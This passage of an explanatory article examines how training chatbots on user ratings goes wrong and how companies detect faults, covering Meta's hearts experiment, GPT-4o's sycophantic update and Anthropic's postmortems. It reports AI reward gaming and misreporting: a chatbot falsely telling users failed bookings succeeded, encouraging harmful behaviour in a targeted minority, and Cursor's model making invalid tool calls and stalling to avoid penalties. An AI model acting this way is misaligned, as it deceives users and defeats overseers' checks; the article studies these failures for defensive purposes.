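Correcting the reward may not be enough either. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they now clean the training prompts as well.

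### Simulated users in 2024, and what followed

The most alarming results are older and come from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had language models play users who rated a small Llama chatbot. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, collected new ratings and repeated this several times.

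In one setting, users talked about problems such as drug use as if to a therapist. Some wanted encouragement to go ahead and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

The other 98% didn't prevent this, because the formula for π(y) applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the information the model has about the user. If the model can distinguish two groups, good ratings from one do little to restrain what it learns to do with the other.

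In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. Ratings could similarly reward an AI search system for claiming it had read a page it failed to open.

The researchers tried two main remedies:

- Mixing in safety data. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour.
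- Filtering with an LLM judge. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, and the judge often failed to recognise this as harmful.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in place.

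The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a small group of users can teach a chatbot to behave badly if they consistently reward the wrong answers and the model can identify them. They can't show how often real users would do this, because the simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, and the paper describes one of its settings as unrealistic.

Companies have since optimised models on feedback from real users. Two of the results, Meta's farewells and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, were milder than those in the simulations. They affected users in general, so they were easier to notice than harm aimed at one person in fifty.

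*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The training uses implicit signals, such as whether the user keeps the model's edits or sends a dissatisfied message. In A/B tests, users were 2.3% more likely to keep the model's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

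The model also learned two ways to game its reward. It has to call a tool to edit a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward again.

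This is the opposite of what happened at Meta, where optimisation halved the number of follow-up questions. Each model had learned what its reward happened to favour rather than when a question is useful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. That is plausible for programmers, who usually respond within an hour and often find out quickly when code doesn't run. It is less reassuring for AI search, where a gardener given bad advice may not see the dead grass until days later.

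### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the main remedies varies a great deal:

| Remedy | Where researchers tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight on ratings | A/B test with real users at Meta | Smaller loss of helpfulness, but still more farewells and safety violations |
| Ratings used only for selection | Later CharacterFlywheel versions, with real users | Engagement recovered, but other things changed too |
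| Feedback given with hindsight | Small models, mostly with simulated raters | True outcomes improved along with satisfaction |
| Helpfulness as a constraint | Not tested | – |

The evidence on using a low weight is the cleanest, because the three Love versions differed only in weight. The moderate version had 35% of the aggressive version's gain in hearts, 28% of its loss in helpfulness and 62% of its increase in "bye". A low weight therefore mostly reduced both the benefit and the harm. The exception was safety violations, which rose by about as much in both versions. The moderate version avoided the worst of the farewells, since Han and colleagues didn't see it say goodbye over and over.

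The recovery after version 12 is weaker evidence for selection than it seems, because Nie and colleagues also capped the win rate, changed the annotation guidelines and adjusted the data to reduce emojis. They report no A/B test comparing thumbs as a direct reward with thumbs used only for selection, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery was due to selection. Selection is still a sensible choice for a company that already has a better main reward, because a mistake in the thumbs model then does less damage.

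Hindsight is the only remedy here that improves the ratings themselves. Liang and colleagues found that it helped with restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses as well as in their simulated shop. They also tested models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model trained only on shopping conversations with immediate ratings did worse than both the original model and the version trained with hindsight. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and the simulator needs data on how things turned out, which a search company often won't have.

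Han and colleagues propose a helpfulness constraint for future work, under which an answer would have to reach a minimum helpfulness score before its Love score counted. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so apparently only the Love reward scored the answers to its prompts, and nothing penalised a premature goodbye. With the constraint, a farewell's Love score could count when the user had just said good night, but not when the user had typed gibberish.

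The constraint can only block faults that lower the helpfulness model's score. If that model was trained on judgements from annotators who didn't check the product label, an answer recommending the wrong weedkiller could score well on helpfulness too. An AI search company would also need a minimum score for factual accuracy, from a model that compares the answer with reliable sources.

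## Detecting failures in a running system

An AI search system can also get worse without any new training, for example when an engineer changes a server setting, a trusted website publishes a mistake, or a voting deadline changes while the index still holds last year's page. Companies test for such faults, but users ask far more questions than any test contains, so companies also watch the ratings for changes.

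Ratings don't need to be as accurate for detecting failures as for estimating quality. The thumbs-up share may be far from the true share of good answers, but a sudden drop in it still suggests that something has gone wrong, provided users haven't changed how they rate. According to Frik and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse data on those systems throughout their lifetime, and a voluntary US framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology covers risk management across the life cycle.

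A team can count thumbs-down ratings by topic, language and model version, and send an alert when a count is unusually high. Someone then groups the comments left with those ratings, reproduces the failure and turns it into a test for every later version.

### Why a daily total isn't enough

Suppose an AI search system gives one million answers a day, users rate 0.5% of them, and 60% of the ratings are negative. The company then gets 3,000 thumbs-down a day. If they arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of 3,000, which is 55.

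Suppose an update makes the system recommend gravel-path weedkillers to people with lawns. Half of the day's 10,000 gardening answers are wrong, and 2% of the people who get a wrong answer notice and press thumbs-down. That adds 100 thumbs-down to the daily total, which has a standard deviation of 55, so the total is 1.8 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone produces a total that high about one day in 30, so probably nobody investigates.

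Gardening has only 1% of the traffic, however, and normally gets about 30 thumbs-down a day, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Within that topic, the extra 100 are 18 standard deviations above normal. In general, if a fault adds a thumbs-down to a topic that normally gets a share s of the total T, the size of the signal is

a / √(s × T)

With s = 1%, looking at the topic alone makes the signal ten times as strong.

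Real counts vary more than this because of weekends, holidays and the news. If each count also swings by about 10% from day to day, the standard deviation of the total is √(3,000 + 300²), or about 305, and the fault is only a third of a standard deviation. For gardening, the standard deviation is √(30 + 3²), or about 6.2, so the same fault is still 16 standard deviations. The company should also divide each count by the number of answers, since a sunny weekend could double the number of gardening questions.

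Splitting ratings by language or model version works the same way. If a new version first goes to 1% of users, the company can compare its ratings with the old version's on the same day, so weekends and news affect both.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example of a fault concentrated in a small part of the traffic. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which didn't seem alarming. Some months later, OpenAI split the mentions by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.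 This led the researchers to find that a reward used to train that personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

Complaints about overfamiliarity started this investigation, but OpenAI found the pattern by counting words in all responses, rated or not. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so mentions of goblins increased again in that model.

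### Choosing a threshold

Smaller groups make real faults easier to see but also produce more false alerts. With 100 topics that each get about 30 thumbs-down a day, an alert set at three standard deviations above the average goes off when a topic reaches 47. Chance alone will cause this about once every four days across all the topics. At four standard deviations the limit is 52, and a false alert comes about once every two months. The lawn fault, with 130 thumbs-down, passes both limits.

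If the company also splits each topic into ten languages, it has 1,000 groups with an average of three thumbs-down each. A limit of three standard deviations above the average is then reached at nine thumbs-down, and chance produces about four false alerts every day. Adding up a week of ratings or setting a higher limit works better for groups this small.

Some companies use a fixed limit instead. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains to Google's programmers why a software test failed. The tool posts its findings in Google's code review system, where a general guideline requires "Not helpful" reports to stay below 10% of a tool's feedback. It ran 224,782 times and received 517 pieces of feedback, a rate of 0.23%. Thirty of the 517 were "Not helpful", which at 5.8% was within the limit.

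But 436 of the 517 were "Please fix", which reviewers press to ask the code's author to act on the finding. The code's authors pressed "Helpful" 51 times and "Not helpful" 30 times. If only these count, the negative share is 37% and the tool fails badly. The true figure is probably much lower, since three experts judged 64 of 71 randomly chosen diagnoses accurate. A company therefore has to decide which responses to count before it sets a limit, and then keep counting the same ones.

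Morandi and Viswanathan propose two alerts for their topic-based system. The first flags a topic when its estimated quality is below 70% and the 95% interval is less than 10 points wide. In the search example, a topic with 1% of traffic gets 50 ratings a day, so reaching an interval that narrow would take about a week. The thumbs-up share in that example is 40% on a normal day, so without a correction for who rates, the rule would eventually flag every topic. The researchers say these limits are only illustrative.

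Their second alert compares two periods and goes off when the ratings are at least ten times more likely if quality differed between the periods than if it stayed the same. This suits fault detection better, because a topic that always gets poor ratings doesn't trigger it. The researchers haven't yet tested either alert on production data.

### Sorting the complaints

One fault can set off several alerts. The bad weedkiller answers might raise the counts for gardening, English and the new model version. In other online services, a single fault can trigger more alerts than people can sort by hand, according to the review *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025). The company can merge alerts that are based on mostly the same rated answers, so that one engineer investigates them together.

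The next step is to read the comments, many of which won't report a fault. In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the 50 million pieces of feedback that six services of the Chinese platform WeChat received in a year. They read a random sample of 10,000 and found that 4,450 had nothing to do with a system fault, even though WeChat had designed the form for reporting problems. For example, one person wanted a yawning emoji, and another wanted to change a user ID that contained an ex-girlfriend's name.

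The researchers then trained a classifier to identify comments that report faults. It labelled 67% of comments as fault reports for the main chat app, but only 11% for the workplace version. Across all six services the share was about a third, compared with 55% in the sample that people had read. The classifier's accuracy of about 90% in tests doesn't explain this gap, so these shares are rough. Still, if a company groups comments without filtering them first, the largest group may be about emojis.

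After filtering, software can group comments by meaning, so that "my grass went brown" and "this stuff killed the lawn" end up together. The number of reports is a reasonable guide to how serious a problem is, but Jiang and colleagues found severe faults that only a few users had reported. Angry wording and long comments were poor guides, and information about the user helped somewhat. A company should therefore have people read some of the small groups too, since one specific comment, such as "the label says not for use on grass", is more useful to engineers than fifty that say only "useless".

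### Reproducing the failure and keeping a test

An engineer now opens a rated answer and asks the same question again. If the fault appears only some of the time, one attempt proves little. When it affects a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 10%, it takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

An unhelpful answer may also be the correct response to bad input. A Google programmer interviewed by Ziftci and colleagues complained that the diagnosis tool had asked for more logs when it should already have had all of them. The researchers found that a bug in the testing infrastructure had kept some log files from being saved after a crash. Retraining the model to sound more certain would have satisfied the programmer and hidden the bug.

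Once the engineer has fixed the fault, the question becomes a permanent test. The test for the lawn question could ask it in several wordings and fail any answer that recommends a product whose label rules out grass. Comparing the text with a stored answer would be too strict, because many different answers can be good. One copy of the test should use the saved web pages to check the writing, and another should search the live index to check retrieval. Each should run several times before a release, since a single run will usually miss a fault that appears in one answer out of ten.

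### When users believe the wrong answer

Suppose the faulty update produces clearer answers with links to real product pages, and nobody notices that the products are for gravel. As before, 5,000 people get the wrong advice, but none of them presses thumbs-down. Gardening gets its usual 30 thumbs-down, so the fault doesn't raise the count in the total, in the topic or in any other group. Neither more traffic nor a lower threshold would help detect it.

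People who check random samples of answers could find the fault more easily by sampling each topic separately. The 5,000 wrong answers are 0.5% of the day's traffic, so a random sample of 400 from all topics would contain about two of them, and the company might dismiss those as ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 20 gardening answers, about ten would be wrong, and the checkers would see at once that the wrong answers all contained the same mistake.

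Checking 20 answers in each of 100 topics takes about 333 hours at ten minutes each. Two or three people could do this over 20 working days, but a fault could then last for weeks before they reach its topic. It makes sense to check topics such as medicines, money and garden chemicals more often than film trivia.

### What complaints revealed about Claude

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

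- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this more common, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- In the same week, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. Claude sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

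Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. By late August, the reports were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic started an investigation. Reports also helped later, when users of an older model, Opus 3, described problems consistent with the compiler bug. Anthropic undid the change for that model on 12 September.

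The reports didn't reveal the causes. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the combined symptoms looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. A chart that marks every change to the system would have made the link easier to see.

Anthropic gives no thumbs counts, and its account covers complaints in general, including those posted online. The earlier example can still show why the first bug was hard to detect. If 0.8% of a million answers went to the wrong servers, half of those were noticeably worse, and 2% of the people who got the worse answers pressed thumbs-down, the total would rise by 80 thumbs-down, or 1.5 standard deviations. Splitting by topic wouldn't help, because the bug affected every topic. But if each record included the type of server that wrote the answer, the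 misrouted answers would have 104 thumbs-down instead of the usual 24, a difference of 16 standard deviations.

Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bug's rarity probably also made it harder to detect. An engineer who tried one prompt repeatedly would need about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, assuming that each attempt was independent. But once a user had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so a few people had a very bad experience while most saw no problem.

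Privacy rules slowed the work further because they limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Under such rules, a thumbs-down is useful partly because it gives engineers a conversation to read. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and planned to run quality tests continuously on the live system. Its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

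Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users complained about Anthropic's programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic again had trouble telling the first reports from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug took more than a week to find, partly because two unrelated experiments obscured it. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it ran a broader set during the investigation.

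Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Both cases suggest that a company can use the number of complaints to decide when to investigate, but needs the details of individual complaints to find the cause.

### Errors that came to light elsewhere

Two weeks after Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, people were sharing absurd answers on social media. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained several of the errors in a blog post on 30 May, Google's *AI Overviews*, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). Hardly anyone had ever asked "How many rocks should I eat?", and few serious pages discuss it, so the overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Advice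 to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza came from a discussion forum. In a few cases, the system had misread a page.

Before the launch, Google had tested the feature on typical queries and a share of live traffic, and had asked testers to try to break it. Rare questions are hard to cover with either such tests or ratings. If users rate 0.5% of answers, a question that two people ask each day gets one rating every 100 days on average. Google doesn't say how users rated the bad overviews. It says user feedback showed higher satisfaction with search results that included overviews, but that could be true even if a few answers were terrible.

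Google looked for patterns in the examples and made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on the use of satire and forum posts. It also found that many of the screenshots were fake, including some showing dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy. A thumbs-down avoids this problem because it comes from the company's own system and so refers to an answer the system really gave.

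A more systematic way to find errors is an audit, in which people choose the questions and check the answers against reliable sources. NPR reported on one before the US midterm elections in November 2026, and Gardner (2026) summarises the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit's researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

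Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the web.

Gardner's summary doesn't discuss users' ratings, so it doesn't show whether people complained about these answers. But auditors can catch errors that users miss. A voter can't tell from the answer alone that a deadline is wrong and may not find out until polling day, whereas an auditor can check the date beforehand. The audit also found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Users can see these failures, so thumbs-down counts split by language might reveal them too.

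### LLM judges and what users write next

Audits need people who know or can find the right answers. An LLM judge is cheaper and can grade answers that nobody rated, so it could notice a rare or believable error. However, it may have the same knowledge gaps as the model that wrote the answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and used a language model to plant four kinds of error in each. In one example, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with feedback that explained the correction and once without. The researchers also used 1,000 real complaints from chatbot conversations.

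A third model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only the cases where feedback was necessary for the fix, so the judge should always have picked the revision made with it:

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
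| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, yet the judge often preferred the answer that still had the problem or called a tie. The judge could detect the planted errors, because it picked the original answer at least 96% of the time over a copy that differed only in the error. But the two revisions differed in many other ways, and the researchers found that the judge tended to favour improvements in style. In a further test, the larger model was 15.5 points less accurate as a judge on questions where it had needed feedback itself.

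A language model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, but it had the correct solution only for the planted errors. Its judgments agreed well with a human's on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the lower half of the table is much less certain.

A general question such as "Which answer is better?" is therefore a poor way to check a repair. After engineers fix the lawn answer, a judge might prefer the old version for its neat layout. It is safer to tell the judge that the product kills grass and ask whether the new answer still recommends it.

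The researchers also tried weaker feedback. When they told the models only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down without a comment conveys, the larger one fixed 89.7% of the planted errors, up from 86.3%. The smaller one fixed 59.5% on the questions in this test, up from 49.2%. Telling the models what was wrong raised these figures to 92.8% and 65.9%. A thumbs-down alone therefore helps a little, and a comment helps more, at least when the user is right, as the simulated users always were.

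Companies can also look for dissatisfaction in what people write after an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected their real complaints by using a language model to search conversations. This method works even if nobody rates the answers, and a company could count such messages by topic, as it does with thumbs-down. But many of these messages don't report faults. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe may then add that it should be vegan. A second model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should affect the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions.

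An AI overview often gets no reply, so a search company must rely more on clicks and rephrased searches, which predict satisfaction only moderately well. A gardener who believes a wrong answer about weedkiller won't complain in words either, and may well reply "thanks, where can I buy it?", which a model that detects satisfaction would count as a success.

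## Deciding whether to release a new version

Before a company releases a new version to everyone, it usually tries it on some of its users in an A/B test. The company assigns users to versions at random, so if the new version gets clearly better ratings, the difference is almost certainly due to the version itself. The company still has to find out whether users rated it higher because its answers were better or for some other reason, such as a warmer tone.

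### How many answers an A/B test needs

Ratings are rare, so an A/B test needs a great many answers. Han and colleagues published the arithmetic for Meta's hearts. Each version answered about a million prompts. The baseline got hearts on 0.1% of its answers, or about 1,000, and the version trained with a small weight on hearts got them on 0.1097%, or about 1,097. The standard error of the difference is

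√( p_t × (1 − p_t) / N + p_c × (1 − p_c) / N )

Here p_c is the baseline's rate, p_t is the new version's rate, and N is the number of prompts per version. The standard error is about 46 hearts per million prompts, so the difference of 97 is 2.1 standard errors. If the versions were equally popular, chance would produce a gap at least this large 3.4% of the time (p = 0.034). The 95% interval for the 9.7% lift runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, so Meta could be fairly confident that the new version got more hearts, but the size of the increase was very uncertain.

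A team that plans a test can turn the formula around:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_t × (1 − p_t) + p_c × (1 − p_c) ] / (p_t − p_c)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit for false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a base rate of 0.1%, the test needs this many prompts:

| True lift in hearts | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 million |
| 10% | 1.6 million |
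| 28% | 230,000 |

With one million prompts per version, the chance of detecting a 10% increase is only 59%. A flat result at that size is also hard to interpret, because it is compatible with a fall of almost 9%.

These figures are too optimistic, because they treat every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users to versions, and one user's reactions tend to resemble each other. Someone who gives hearts freely may send fifty prompts, and all fifty go to the same version. If each user sends m prompts and ρ is the correlation between two reactions from the same user, the variance grows by a factor of

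1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If m is 10 and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the standard error is 1.2 times as large. The p-value for the 9.7% lift rises from 0.034 to about 0.08, and the test for a 10% lift needs 2.4 million prompts per version instead of 1.6 million. Any factor above 1.17 would raise Meta's p-value above 0.05. The 28% lift of the more aggressive version would remain clearly significant. A company can avoid the problem by calculating the standard error from differences between users rather than between prompts.

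### Predicting the ratings in advance

A/B tests expose real people to a version that may be bad, so it would help to know the result beforehand. Han and colleagues tried to predict it with the reward model that predicts hearts. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, and used the reward model to score each one's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's earlier A/B tests.

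This result is useful because the company can look for the reason before any user sees the new version if the score predicts a large drop in hearts. But the correlation is based on only ten versions, so the usual 95% interval is wide, from about 0.80 to 0.99. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predictions are the right size, since it would still be 0.95 if the reward model predicted changes ten times too large. Readers can't check the size because Meta removed the numbers from its chart.

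The correlation is with hearts, so it can't show that the preferred versions were more accurate or more helpful. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

They also conclude that the method would work for "an arbitrary new LLM", which goes beyond their evidence. The three versions in Meta's main experiment came out in the predicted order, but version 12 of Meta's AI characters scored very well on users' conversations and then had disappointing results in its A/B test. A model trained on the score can learn to raise it in ways that users don't reward, as with the premature goodbyes, so the score is probably least reliable for the versions a company has trained most heavily to raise it.

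### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of good A/B results leading to a bad release. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

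It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, describes teaching its models with thumbs ratings as an existing practice. Only the second account, from 2 May, calls the reward based on these ratings "additional". OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before, or given them less weight.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

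Picking the most popular of several candidates selects again for whatever users like, and it also favours candidates that scored well by chance. If five equally good versions each answered a million prompts and received hearts at Meta's base rate, the winner's measured rate would on average be 3.7% higher than its true rate.

The offline tests, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good too. The only warning came from experienced staff who talked with the model before the launch, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a stronger warning. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users,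 and that three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the Slack discussion never became a formal objection.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and good quantitative results. It released the new version because trial users had responded well, a decision it has since called wrong.

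The launch and the reversal took less than a week:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- Friday 25 April: The rollout finished. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: OpenAI watched early usage and feedback while users complained about absurd flattery. One had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
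- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began a full return to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.
- Tuesday 29 April: Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow "hopefully later today", as Fortune reported. OpenAI published its first account.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI published the longer account, with its explanation of the cause.

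The previous version, from late March, wasn't safe to return to because it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The A/B test also had a weakness, because it compared HH with a model that already flattered people. A series of small increases in flattery could each pass such a comparison.

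A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked HH. The test also wasn't independent of the training, because thumbs ratings were used both as a reward and as one of the measures of success. Return visits also went up, so OpenAI couldn't have spotted the problem from them. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But if the company measures long-term satisfaction by whether people come back, a flattering model could still score higher.

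### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI is much firmer about what it did than about why the model changed:

| Claim | How OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | As a fact |
| Training included an additional reward from thumbs ratings | As a fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | As a fact |
| OpenAI launched despite some testers' doubts | As a fact |
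| Several changes together tipped the balance | "early assessment", "may have played a part" |
| The changes weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check | "we believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The explanation is plausible. Suppose the existing rewards score a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, and two separate changes each narrow that gap by 0.2 points. Either change alone leaves flattery 0.1 points behind, so training still discourages it, but the two together put it 0.1 points ahead, and training makes it more common. Engineers who tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

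To confirm this, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the thumbs reward, then without each of the other changes, and compare the results. Neither account reports such an experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than the company, writing that teams inside OpenAI found the "culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Their sources may have seen evidence that OpenAI hasn't published, but outsiders can say only that the thumbs reward probably contributed, and can't measure how much.

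Some critics thought OpenAI shouldn't have used the ratings in training at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the detailed account but considered it risky to include any thumbs-up data, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly the company's chief executive in 2023, objected to any reward that comes from users, arguing that a model that games their approval learns to manipulate them, whereas gaming a mathematics test produces some bad answers.

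Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence for Lowe's worry than the GPT-4o episode, where too many things changed at once to settle the question. Even a small weight on hearts had side effects. Dropping thumbs-up and keeping thumbs-down wouldn't remove the risk, because in the vaccine example the believers gave the correct answer a thumbs-down. OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on ratings. Its next major model has a component that decides whether a question goes to a fast model or a slower one, and that component learns partly from how often users prefer the responses.

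### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's safety tests could already block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company promised to also treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

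Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, praised the company for admitting that it had no sycophancy test and hoped it would now write a test for every goal in the Model Spec. Tests for the other goals matter because a sycophancy test won't catch the next unwanted trait. OpenAI could still catch that trait if it keeps its promise about testers' impressions, even under pressure.

OpenAI faced that pressure in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate what users said. Many users were upset at losing a model they had grown attached to, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a forum post, quotes the announcement, which describes the changes as subtle and reports no rise in sycophancy in internal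 tests. This was an improvement on April, when the company had made a much larger change without explaining it, although the post complains that "Great question!" had begun to appear where it hadn't before.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with such a goal will be tempted to make too much of good ratings.

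### How companies test for sycophancy

OpenAI wrote a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a sycophantic response, then scored models' answers to them. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document about the model's safety and testing, reports that GPT-5's main model did nearly three times as well as GPT-4o.

However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the score detects. OpenAI's second measurement is therefore more convincing. In early A/B tests, it checked a random sample of the model's responses to real users for sycophancy. The rate was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The card doesn't report GPT-4o's rate, so it is unclear whether sycophancy was common or rare to begin with. Still, this is a much better use of an A/B test than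 counting thumbs, because it measures sycophancy directly.

Anthropic's automated audit rates each model from 1 to 10 for unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports the scores for two recent models, based on roughly 4,000 investigations of each. In independent research, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) counted how often 17 models gave up their position on a topic.

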